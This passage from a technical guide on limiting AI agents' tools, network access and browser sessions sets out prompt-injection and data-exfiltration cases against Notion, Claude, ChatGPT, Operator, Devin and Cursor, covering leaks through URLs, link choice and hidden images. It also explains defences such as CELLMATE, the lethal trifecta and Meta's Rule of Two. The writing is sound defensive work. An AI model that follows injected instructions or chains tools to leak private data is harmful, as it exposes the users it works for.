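Developers can make an allowlist entry narrower than a whole host. GitHub lets users of its Copilot cloud agent limit an entry to one part of a site, such as one project's folder on the company's package server. Codex's cloud version has an option to permit only requests meant for fetching. This helps with package registries, because publishing a package normally takes another kind of request.

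Such rules require a proxy that can read the requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's built-in proxy can read only the host name. It can permit all of GitHub, but not just one project on it. Anthropic lets organisations connect their own proxy, which can decrypt the traffic and apply finer rules, but they then have to run software that can read everything the agent sends.

The Cowork repair narrows an allowlist entry by account. Claude Code's cloud version limits GitHub access in a similar way, using the same design as the separate service that holds the shop's refund key. The sandbox contains only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that credential and what the request would do, for example whether it changes only the branch (a separate line of work in a project) that the user has chosen. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub key and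 sends the request on.

A related but separate protection covers keys. In OpenAI's shell, the model and its programs receive only a placeholder for each key, and a component outside the container inserts the real key in requests to approved addresses. This makes the developer's key hard to steal, but it would not have stopped the Cowork leak, because the attacker supplied his own key.

GitHub acknowledges that its firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell, does not cover Model Context Protocol servers or setup steps, and might not stop a sophisticated attack. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change, listing the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then see an attempted leak, but a leak through a permitted address produces no warning.

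### No network, a short list or an open network

The choice of network setting determines what a developer can count on. The table assumes that the sandbox covers every tool that runs code.

| Network setting | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Code in the sandbox can't contact another machine | Damage to writable files, and misleading output for the model or a person |
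| Short list | Every connection goes to a listed host, if the filter works | Any use of any function those hosts offer, with anyone's account |
| Open | Nothing about where data goes | Sending any readable data anywhere, and contacting any machine |

A sandbox with no network access offers by far the simplest guarantee, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about outside services. But the guarantee covers only the code in the sandbox. The model's input still goes to the company that runs the model, and any tool outside the sandbox keeps its own access. Codex, for example, can search the web while its commands run offline. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant new instructions.

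A short list gives a weaker guarantee. It stops code from sending data directly to an attacker's server and from connecting by accident to places the agent has no reason to contact. But a determined attacker can still get data out through a single listed service that accepts data from strangers. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the least restrictive service on the list, and the developer has to know that service well enough to judge it.

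If the sandbox has open network access, the remaining protection is to keep sensitive data out of it. An agent that analyses public data in a fresh container, without keys or private files, has little to leak, but it could still misuse the connection against other people's systems.

Readers can't tell from the word "sandbox" which of these settings a product uses. OpenAI's hosted shell has no outside connection by default. OpenAI says that a newer product, which gives agents a hosted Linux workspace, allows all outgoing connections unless the developer chooses otherwise. Its restricted setting accepts up to 100 exact host names, and if a site redirects to another host, both need an entry. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI says that it permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

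The shop's support assistant needs an interpreter only for arithmetic, so it should have no network access. The website agent needs packages, and a short list of permitted addresses that includes a registry would let it fetch them when it needs them. If the developer knows in advance which packages the project uses, she can get more protection by installing them, removing the keys and cutting the connection before the agent starts. She would then have to repeat the setup each time the agent needed a new package, and upload the finished website herself.

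## Browsers and open web access

Developers who keep shells and interpreters off an allowlist often still grant "web access", because an assistant that can't look anything up is of limited use. The phrase can mean three different kinds of tool. A search tool sends a query to a search company and returns a list of results. A fetching tool retrieves the page at a given address. A full browser displays pages, clicks, types and fills in forms, and it may be logged in to the user's accounts.

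Suppose the shop's website agent has to find out what delivery companies charge. With search alone, it can read short extracts from their price lists. It can affect little outside the shop this way, though the search company sees its queries and the results may contain text that hijacks it. With a fetching tool, the agent can read the full price lists, but it can also contact any server on the public internet. With a browser, it can also open an account with a delivery company and order a van.

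A tool's name doesn't always show which of these a developer has granted. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of blog posts on data theft from AI systems, describes a flaw that Abi Raghuram reported in the note-taking product Notion in September 2025. Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could therefore make the agent write a company's private client list into an address at the attacker's site and "search" for that address. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

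### How a fetch sends data out

To fetch a page, the tool sends the page's address to the site's server. Whoever runs the server can record the whole address, which can contain much more than the page's name. If an attacker runs the server and a hijacked model opens an address ending with a customer's phone number, the attacker gets the number even if no page exists at that address.

Anthropic designed its fetching tool with this in mind. When it came out in September 2025, the tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's messages or earlier search results, and refused any that the model had composed itself. The harness can enforce such a rule by comparing text, without judging anyone's intentions. Willison considered it good protection against the usual attack, but pointed out that many applications paste text from outside sources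 into the user's messages, where an attacker's address would count as the user's own.

In July 2026 he described another gap, which Ayush Paul had found in the consumer version of Claude. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker could put many links on a page and learn something from which one the model chose, even though the model hadn't written any of the addresses. A choice among 32 links can carry five bits of information, and enough choices can spell out a name. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also removed a normal way for Claude to do research.

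An application can fetch web content even if its allowlist contains no tool for fetching it. Many chat programs automatically load an image when the model's reply includes the image's address. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that used this behavior in the ChatGPT app for macOS. Injected text caused the app to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server in the addresses of invisible images. OpenAI's fix added a check on the addresses ChatGPT connects to.

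A list of permitted sites, like a list of permitted addresses for code, helps only if every site on it is safe to contact. Google's programming tool Antigravity restricted its browser to a default list, but according to Willison, the list included a site where anyone can set up a log of incoming requests. Salesforce had a list of domains from which its agent's replies could load images. One of those domains was presumably harmless when it was listed, but its registration expired, and security researchers bought it and received the leaked data themselves.

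OpenAI now offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says the setting doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading injected text, so an attacker could still distort an answer. Willison approves of the design because it removes one of the three conditions he considers necessary for data theft and doesn't rely on another AI model's judgment. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and says it reduces functionality.

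### Requests that change something

Web requests come in several kinds. By convention, a GET request retrieves something and a POST request submits something. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper whose browser sends Amazon a GET request to view the cart and POST requests to update it or place the order. A developer might conclude that a tool limited to GET requests can only read.

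But the site's programmers decide what a request does, and some sites act on a plain GET. Many emails contain a link that cancels a subscription or confirms a booking as soon as somebody opens it. If the shop's order emails included a cancellation link like that, a fetching tool would cancel the order by opening it. This could happen by accident, because a model may open a link just to find out what it is for.

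Such links usually contain a long secret code that lets them work without a login, so a fetching tool without any account can still act for the customer. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. Permitting only requests meant for fetching, as an option in Codex's cloud version does, offers no protection in these cases.

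### A browser as a general tool

A browser agent usually has only a few tools, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and going to an address, but every website it can reach adds its own functions. The same click tool can open an email, delete it or transfer money.

The agent's authority comes mostly from logged-in sessions. When a user signs in, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests. The site then treats those requests as hers, even if the agent made them, and regardless of what the agent had read beforehand. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but here the accounts the user is signed in to are at risk, rather than a billing file.

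OpenAI's guide *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension, which lets Codex operate the Chrome browser, for tasks that need these sessions, on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. When the user installs it, Chrome may ask her to let the extension "read and change all your data on all websites". Only Codex's own settings then narrow that access.

A logged-in session can let an agent bypass even the separate service that protects the shop's refund key. If the developer is logged in to the payment company's website, an agent that uses her browser can refund a $900 order in full with a few clicks.

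A session can also give an agent access to other accounts. Many sites let people reset a password by email, so an agent with access to someone's mailbox may be able to get into accounts that person never opened in that browser.

Some websites also run code. In a hosted notebook, a visitor types a program into a page and the site's computers run it. Cloud companies offer shells in a browser tab, and other sites offer AI models with their own tools. An allowlist that permits open browsing may therefore let a model run code even if code execution isn't on the list, because the harness receives only clicks and typed text.

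If a model uses its browser to run code on a website, the code runs on the site's machine, so it can't directly delete files on the user's laptop. But a shell on a cloud provider's site may have the user's permissions on her company's servers. And if the browser's allowlist includes a hosted notebook with open internet access, a program in the notebook can contact sites that aren't on the list.

*Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* states that the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, could not "run code in the browser", download files or install extensions. Those limits protected the user's computer. The stated limits don't include running code on a website's own servers by typing it into a page.

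### Personal data carried between two sites

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI. A user asked Operator to investigate an issue on GitHub. Anyone can post an issue in a public project, and this one contained text that led the agent to an attacker's page. The agent then went to another site where the user was logged in, copied personal details from the settings page and entered them in a text box on the attacker's page, which captured them immediately.

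A browser's same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading a user's data on another, so the attacker's page couldn't have read the settings page directly. But the policy doesn't stop the user from copying data between tabs, and it didn't stop the agent from doing so either.

Opening a page, copying text and typing into a box are ordinary actions for a browser agent, and Operator had to be able to do all of them. The fault lay in how the actions were combined and whose instructions they served, and a list of permitted actions doesn't specify either. Christodorescu and colleagues advise against asking the user to confirm every page visit, since users may lack the expertise or patience to judge the requests. They would prefer to isolate the agent or track where data came from, but consider this an open problem for AI models.

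### A web page that led to a terminal

Some agents control a whole desktop instead of a single browser, by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. Christodorescu and colleagues report a demonstration in which a web page led such an agent to copy text from the page into a terminal, the window where people type shell commands. The computer then ran the text as a command. Criminals had already used the same trick on people.

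The agent didn't need a shell tool for this because it could click on the desktop's terminal. If a developer gives an agent control of the screen, the allowlist in effect includes every program the user could open.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend a hard boundary between web content and powerful system tools, so that an agent can't move text from the browser into a terminal without the user's consent. They acknowledge that this makes the agent less useful and leaves the user to judge whether the text is harmless. Confining the agent to the browser, as Atlas did, avoids this attack more simply.

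### From clicks to web requests

A harness could restrict clicks and keystrokes, but a sensible rule would be hard to write because the same screen position may hold a "next page" button on one site and a "delete account" button on another. The button at that position may also change on a single page when a banner appears or the user resizes the window. Security engineers call this a semantic gap, meaning that the rule a person has in mind and the events the software can check are described at different levels.

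Rules about which sites an agent may visit have a similar weakness if they apply only to the tool for entering an address. In a preliminary test by Meng and colleagues, an agent without permission to go directly to a site reached it through search results instead. An attacker's page can also change after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks.

Meng and colleagues propose CELLMATE, which checks web requests. Whatever the agent clicks, it can add a login key to a GitLab account only if the browser sends GitLab a particular POST request. That request has a stable meaning, and the browser can block it.

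For each site, the system needs a list that matches types of requests to named actions, such as "place order". Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap. The site's developers, or someone else users trust, then write policies that allow an action, forbid it or attach a condition to it.

When the user gives the agent a task, a language model decides which sites the task involves and picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish. The model is given only the user's words and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence its choice. If the user approves the selection, a Chrome extension checks every request against it for the rest of the task, and requests to unrelated sites fail by default.

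Conditions, such as letting the agent spend up to $50 on Amazon, take more work to enforce. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand and store it. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date. The prototype reduces this risk by slowing down rapid actions. A limit on each order also lets the agent buy two carts at $49 each, a problem similar to the ten calls to the shop's refund tool. To prevent this, CELLMATE can optionally count requests and permit only one.

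### What the CELLMATE tests measured

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 tasks involving shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Three leading models of late 2025 chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. On 32 shopping tasks where the models also had to fill in a condition, such as a price limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors granted too much, and others left out a permission that the agent needed. In one case a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. A user who notices such mistakes can correct them before approving.

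Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement separately, using 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. They wrote the scripts because the injected text in an existing benchmark rarely succeeded against the models (below 17% of the time for one model and below 7% for the others), so it would have been a poor test of the enforcement. Among other things, the scripts tried to delete projects, steal access keys and add an attacker as a collaborator. The active policies permitted only reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

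That is good evidence that the barrier works without the model's cooperation. It is weak evidence about how much harm an agent could do within its permissions, because the researchers chose attacks that needed forbidden actions. They left out the benchmark's Reddit scenarios, where commenting is part of the task and the harm is in the comment's text. An agent with permission to comment on a GitLab issue could still put private information in its comment.

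Speed is unlikely to be a problem. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 with 300. A browser agent normally spends more time than that waiting for its model to respond.

The bigger difficulty is writing and maintaining the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries. A sitemap should cover every action on the site that matters for security, and somebody has to update it whenever the site changes in a relevant way. Where an entry is missing or wrong, CELLMATE gives the user no extra protection. The system also can't yet interpret traffic over WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

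Meng and colleagues expect sites to cooperate in order to protect their users, and they compare a sitemap to the documentation that developers already write. They also doubt that most websites will soon offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, noting that it took about two decades for most sites to adopt encryption. The same doubt applies to sitemaps, although an outside group could write them, much as volunteers maintain the filter lists for ad blockers.

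OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a related feature, in which websites give ChatGPT named tools, such as one for editing a document, so that it doesn't have to rely on clicks alone. The user can see whether each tool reads information or makes changes. These tools would make allowlist entries meaningful again, but only on sites whose owners provide them. When a site offers no suitable tool, ChatGPT may go back to ordinary browsing, so withholding a named tool wouldn't by itself prevent the action.

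### Limits on which sites an agent may use

The Operator attack required a visit to the attacker's page, a session on another site and permission to type the user's details. Browser makers now offer ways to restrict all three.

Codex's Chrome extension prompts the user for approval before it works on each new website, which it identifies by host name. The user can allow the site for one conversation, allow it permanently or decline. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, also prompts the user about each new site by default. The user can instead let ChatGPT evaluate the addresses or allow every site. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI labels allowing every site "not recommended".

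Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude first proposes a plan that names the sites it will use. If the user approves, Claude can work on those sites but needs permission for any others. Companies can also set a fixed allowlist. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* says this list determines which addresses Claude can visit and act on, and recommends starting with a short one.

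A fixed list that omitted the attacker's page would have stopped the Operator attack at that point. An approval request would have stopped it only if the user had declined in the middle of a task she wanted finished. Both kinds of limit apply to whole sites, so neither restricts what the agent does on an allowed site. Anthropic warns that if a user always allows actions on a site, Claude may take unintended actions across it. Even with a strict list that includes GitHub, an attacker who can post there might get the agent to publish private details on the site.

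Anthropic also blocks certain categories of site, including known sources of pirated content, but admits in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it has probably missed some, which is the usual weakness of a denylist.

According to Google, Chrome restricts its agent to sites relevant to the user's task. In principle, this is closer to least privilege than a permanent list, but someone or something has to judge which sites are relevant. Meng and colleagues say that Chrome distinguishes only between permission to read a site and permission to both read and change it. Permission to update a shopping cart would then presumably include permission to place the order.

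### Browsing without the user's accounts

Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the user's existing cookies and couldn't enter her accounts without specific approval. In this mode, the Operator attack would have had no private settings page to copy from. This is a much simpler guarantee than a site list because nobody has to assess each site. Unless the user signs in, the agent has the same access as any anonymous visitor. It can still disclose anything in its conversation and use any function that a site offers to the public.

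Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that OpenAI has since moved many of Atlas's features to a Chrome extension, which can act on sites where the user is already signed in.

The cloud browser can also now use signed-in accounts. An early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that saved cookies did not allow the browser to sign in to websites at launch. The current version says that the user can sign in through a secure form and that the session persists for future tasks until it expires. The model never sees the password, which protects the password from theft, but the model can still use an account that is already open.

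ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps its sessions separate from Chrome's. If the shop's developer signs in there only to the delivery company, a hijacked agent in that browser can't immediately use her email or payment account. She has to avoid signing in to other accounts there, since each new login gives the agent access that a later task may not need.

### Confirming sensitive actions

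A browser tool can require approval for particular actions even on an approved site. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it shares personal information, buys something, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. It asks immediately before sharing sensitive information, even if the user approved the site earlier, and explains what it will send and where.

In the Operator attack, the data left as soon as it was in the text box, so an approval prompt that appeared only when the agent pressed "submit" would have come too late. Anthropic requires approval before Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a page, which is early enough if the software recognises the information as sensitive.

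A confirmation prompt can appear only if the system recognises that an action needs confirming. CELLMATE can recognise a purchase because a sitemap identifies the request. Without such help, the system has to infer from the page that a click will buy something, and if it misses the purchase, no prompt appears. Even when a prompt appears, the user may approve it without reading it. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI says its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks".

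Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take even with permission, including purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletions and following instructions from emails or web content. Code could in principle block a purchase on a known site, but no simple check could enforce the ban on following instructions from web content, because that would require solving prompt injection. The guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces the list, but it says that Claude's actions aren't checked automatically in the mode that skips all approvals. This suggests that the prohibitions depend on the model's own behaviour, at least in that mode.

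Google has a second model review each action that Chrome's agent proposes. According to 9to5Google, the reviewer receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't feed it instructions directly. The reviewer can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Google describes its defences as partly deterministic and partly probabilistic, and a model's veto is probabilistic.

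Websites can set their own limits on an agent if they can recognise it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests, so a site's owner can verify that they come from ChatGPT. OpenAI offers this mainly to help the agent get past filters that block automated visitors. A payment company could use the same signature to refuse large refunds when the agent requests them, even if the agent is logged in as a shop's owner. An agent working in the owner's own Chrome would presumably be harder to distinguish from the owner.

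## How harmless tools combine into broad power

The attack on ChatGPT Operator combined ordinary browsing actions to leak personal details. Much narrower tools can combine in the same way. Two tools that each pass a careful review can let a model do something that neither allows by itself when both are on its allowlist.

### Reachable effects of a set

The definition of reachable effects extends easily from one tool to a whole list, if each call in the sequence may use any tool on it. For two tools *t* and *u*, the set of states they could produce together from the current state *s* contains everything that either could reach alone:

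R({*t*, *u*}, *s*) ⊇ R(*t*, *s*) ∪ R(*u*, *s*)

Tools can often do more together than they can separately, and part of the difference is expected. For example, an assistant that can issue refunds and send receipts can do both for the same customer, and a developer who approved each tool has in effect approved the combination.

Problems arise when a call to one tool changes what another can do. Suppose a call to tool *t* changes the system's state from *s* to *s*′. A call to tool *u* may then have effects that no call to *u* could have had in *s*. A developer who reviewed *u* probably considered what it could do in *s*.

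One tool call can affect a later one through a side effect, such as changing a file that the later call uses. The model can also connect two calls by writing part of the first one's output into the arguments of the second. In that case, neither tool's code shows the connection.

### Editing tests and running them

Suppose the shop's developer replaces the website agent's shell with two narrow tools. One edits files in the project's test folder and can't touch the live website. The other runs the tests and returns the results. It looks even safer, because it takes no arguments and the model can choose only when to call it.

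A test is a program, so an agent that can write and run tests can run any code it writes, with all the permissions of the test process. If the tests run under the developer's account and the payment key is in a settings file there, the agent can read the key, even though the allowlist contains no shell, interpreter or tool for reading settings.

Making the test folder read-only and letting the agent edit only the website's own code doesn't help, because the tests run that code. Any agent that can change a program and then run it has a general tool, whatever its tools are named on the list. A programming agent that couldn't do both would be of little use.

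The developer can still control what the test process is allowed to do. If the tests run in a sandbox with made-up orders and no payment key, the agent can run any program there but can't refund anyone.

The same thing happens whenever one tool writes something that another part of the system treats as instructions. For example, a tool that edits mail-forwarding rules changes what happens to every message that arrives afterwards. The part that carries out the instructions may not be on the allowlist. If the shop's systems run the tests automatically after each code change, the model needs only the editing tool to get its code run.

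### Reading files and fetching pages

Suppose the agent has one tool that reads files in the shop's document folder and another that fetches web pages. The file reader sends nothing to outsiders, and the fetching tool can contact any server but can't read the shop's files. With both, the model can read the customer list and send part of it to somebody else's server by including it in the address of a page it fetches.

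The fetching tool alone could in principle have disclosed a customer's phone number, because the model might have typed the right digits by chance, just as it might guess the refund key using an interpreter. With the file reader, the model can find out which of the addresses it could already open contains a real phone number. The reading and fetching tools together therefore expand what someone could achieve with realistic effort, whereas the editing and testing tools make new things possible.

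An attacker won't care about this distinction, but it affects what a harness can check. The harness could detect that a test file has changed since someone last approved it. When the model reads a file and fetches a page, no file changes, both calls are valid, and only some text in the model's context connects them.

In an example from *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent's instructions for routine maintenance tell it to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, a public entry that computers use to find a website. The value is actually the server's secret key, and whoever controls that web domain can read the record. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both ordinary tasks, but together they expose the key. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found more generally in *STAC* that current agents will usually complete a harmful sequence of tool calls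 if each earlier call looks harmless.

### How Devin exposed its own files

The programming agent Devin had a tool for showing people a website it was still building. The tool made one port, a numbered connection point on Devin's machine, reachable from the internet. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which injected text on a web page led Devin to start a server that gave access to the machine's entire file system, use the tool to make that server public, and send the address to the attacker.

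Adding a narrow tool next to a general one makes no difference if both have the same authority. Devin also had a shell, but the port tool presumably had authority that the shell lacked. A program on Devin's machine could start a server, but outsiders could connect to it only after the port tool exposed it. A developer who adds a narrow tool alongside a shell should therefore check whether the tool can reach past the boundary around the shell.

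Christodorescu and colleagues consider the port tool too broad because it could expose any port. They suggest limiting it to a safe range that only someone outside the sandbox can change, though they note that the right range may depend on the task. This limit would not be enough if the agent could start its own server on a permitted port, since the port number doesn't determine what the server offers. A tool that published one fixed folder would be easier to review.

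### Twenty tools and 160,000 sequences

A developer can review 20 tools one by one in an afternoon. To review what they do together, she would have to consider sequences of calls, and there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences of four. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 333 eight-hour days, and a twenty-first tool would add 34,481 more sequences.

These figures don't count the arguments passed to each call, which often decide whether a sequence is harmful. Reading a file and then fetching a web page is harmless if the file is a public price list, but it leaks data if the file is the customer list and part of it is included in the page's address. An attacker can also make more than four calls.

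However, the job is smaller than the count suggests. Most of the sequences are pointless, and a reviewer can ignore the order and ask only which tools are dangerous together. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is about three days' work at one minute each. That review would have been enough to find both of the examples above, provided the reviewer remembered that tests are programs and that addresses can carry data.

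*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a method that avoids going through the sequences. The reviewer lists what the system can do at the start and the rules for which abilities together produce a new one. A computer then adds every ability the rules allow, repeating until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure of the starting set.

The website agent could start with the abilities to edit tests, run tests and contact the internet. By one rule, an agent that can edit and run tests can run any program. By a second, a program on this machine can read the payment key. By a third, a program with the key and an internet connection can refund any order. After three rounds, the closure contains unlimited refunds, although no tool on the list issues refunds. The time needed to compute the closure grows roughly with the number of abilities and the total length of the rules,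 so a computer can handle even a long list very quickly.

Spera proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In the smallest example, a single rule lets two harmless abilities together produce a forbidden one. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one ability, because one of the two sets could then already reach anything the combined set could. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known about this effect and claims only to have made it precise for AI agents.

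In 900 recorded agent tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% had a step that depended on several abilities at once. This doesn't mean that 42.6% of the tasks were dangerous. Booking a trip, for example, may require both a price and a visa check. But it does suggest that tools often work together in ordinary use, so a developer can't treat such combinations as rare. (Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method.)

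The calculation is unreliable if the rules are incomplete. For example, if no rule records that a test can run any program, the closure will look safe. Denylists have the same weakness. The method also treats an ability as permanent once the system has gained it, so it can't represent a key that expires.

### Whether a right can leak

Spera's calculation always finishes because the list of possible abilities is fixed. The question is much harder in systems that let a program create new accounts or files and hand out permissions for them. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied whether it is possible to predict where a permission might end up in such a system.

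Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or owning a file. Commands change the table if certain rights are already present. One command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. The safety problem is whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that didn't have it.

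Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine whether a right can leak in every system of this kind, because the commands can make the table work as a computer. The cells store its memory, the commands carry out its steps, and a right leaks exactly when the computation finishes. A general method for detecting leaks would therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing had proved impossible.

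The problem becomes solvable under various restrictions. If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible contents, and a computer could in principle try them all. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* explains another case, where each command makes only one change. A command that creates a user can't give that user any rights at the same time, so new users are all alike, and the analysis has to add at most one. This case is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance.

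*Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on these models, describes a more encouraging result from the same year, a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which the time needed to check for leaks grows only in proportion to the system's size. Programs can still create new objects, but rights can move in only a few fixed ways.

The shop's assistant can still be analysed despite the theorem of 1976. It has three fixed tools and no way to create permissions, which puts it well within the solvable cases. The theorem does rule out a checker that would work for every set of tools a developer might connect. An agent is most likely to fall into the hard cases when it can issue keys, create accounts, start other agents or edit its own allowlist. A developer who wants to predict what a list permits has good reason to leave such tools off it.

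A system that passes the test may still leak information. The table records who may read a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterward. An agent can leak the customer list by reading it and putting it in a web address, using only two rights it had from the start.

### Harmless fragments of code

Another old result is that attackers can build programs entirely from approved parts. A flaw in a program sometimes lets an attacker write data into its memory. Many systems therefore keep writable memory separate from the memory that holds runnable code. The attacker's data can't run as code, so the code that was already there is in effect an allowlist.

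Attackers responded by calling whole functions that were already in memory. Hovav Shacham's 2007 paper *The geometry of innocent flesh on the bone*, which Amer and colleagues cite, showed that removing the dangerous functions would not be enough to stop them. An ordinary software library contains many fragments, each only a few instructions long, that end by jumping to an address stored in memory. An attacker who controls those addresses controls the order in which the fragments run. Shacham found enough fragments in a standard library to carry out any computation. The method became known as return-oriented programming.

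The memory protection worked as intended, since no new code ran. Inspecting the fragments one by one would not have helped either, because a fragment that adds two numbers or copies a value is harmless by itself.

An attacker who hijacks an agent's model immediately controls the order of tool calls, because the model normally chooses that order. Shacham's attacker had to exploit a flaw to get this kind of control.

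A few narrow tools don't necessarily combine into a general-purpose computer the way fragments of a software library can, because a library contains thousands of fragments, including ones that read and write memory. No sequence of order lookups and help-page searches will delete a file, for example. Return-oriented programming also gives the attacker only the authority that the attacked program already had, though the attacker can use all of it rather than just the small part the programmer intended. Similarly, a model is limited to the combined authority of its tools, plus whatever it gains from keys and permissions it finds while using them.

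### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) offers developers a rule of thumb that doesn't require them to go through sequences of tool calls or write formal rules. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three abilities, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: it can access private data, take in text that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world.

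The untrusted text lets the attacker instruct the model to take the private data and send it out through the outside connection. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. In a later post, Willison writes that removing one of them is the only reliable protection, and that the outside connection is usually the easiest to remove.

Willison lists 17 cases in AI products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. But no company can make such a fix for a user who combines tools from several makers. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to combine tools this way.

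Christodorescu and colleagues describe such a case in the code editor Cursor. A developer had connected it to Jira, a service where companies track their work, and a malicious Jira ticket led Cursor to leak secrets from a project and keys from the developer's own computer. The attack combined the attacker's text, which came in through Jira, with Cursor's access to private files. It worked only if the developer had turned off approval for Jira requests or let Cursor run almost everything without asking.

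The outside connection can be hard to recognise. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant hid private data in an ordinary-looking link in its answer, and clicking the link sent the data out. An assistant that can only write replies may therefore have all three properties if its replies can contain links.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A hijacked agent could also delete a database or send out fraudulent messages without disclosing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, changes the three properties to include this kind of damage:

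| Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Communicating externally | Changing state or communicating externally |

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check. Willison, by contrast, tells users to avoid the combination entirely.

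The name comes from a rule that Chromium browser programmers have followed since 2019. *The Rule Of 2* (Willison, 2025) explains that code in Chromium may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, high privilege and a programming language in which memory errors are easy to make.

Meta uses an email assistant as an example. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, which keeps the attacker's text out. She can run it in a test environment without real data. Or she can let it read everything but allow it to send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In practice, only the last option lets the assistant handle a normal inbox.

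An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. Meta suggests that an agent could start on the open internet without private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. If the agent read the internal data first and went online afterwards, the data would still be in its context, and a malicious page could trick the agent into revealing it. A harness that changes the tool list during a session therefore has to track what the model has already read.

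Both rules assume that nobody can reliably filter out injected text. Willison supports this with an October 2025 study in which researchers tested 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

### When two properties are enough to do harm

Willison praised Meta's rule but soon objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data.

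Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without this property can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter for the user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk". It describes the rule as a minimum that agents should meet, not as sufficient security.

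The reply answers the objection but makes the rule less informative. If a system counts as sensitive whenever damage to it would matter, then an agent without access to sensitive systems is harmless almost by definition. The developer's main task is then to decide which systems are sensitive. She may not include the test folder until she remembers that its contents run with her permissions.

The other pairs leave risks too. An agent that reads only trusted text but can change the shop's live database may still delete it by mistake. An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can't act on either may still give its user a false answer that the user then acts on. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or misinformation, and calls it a supplement to least privilege rather than a substitute.

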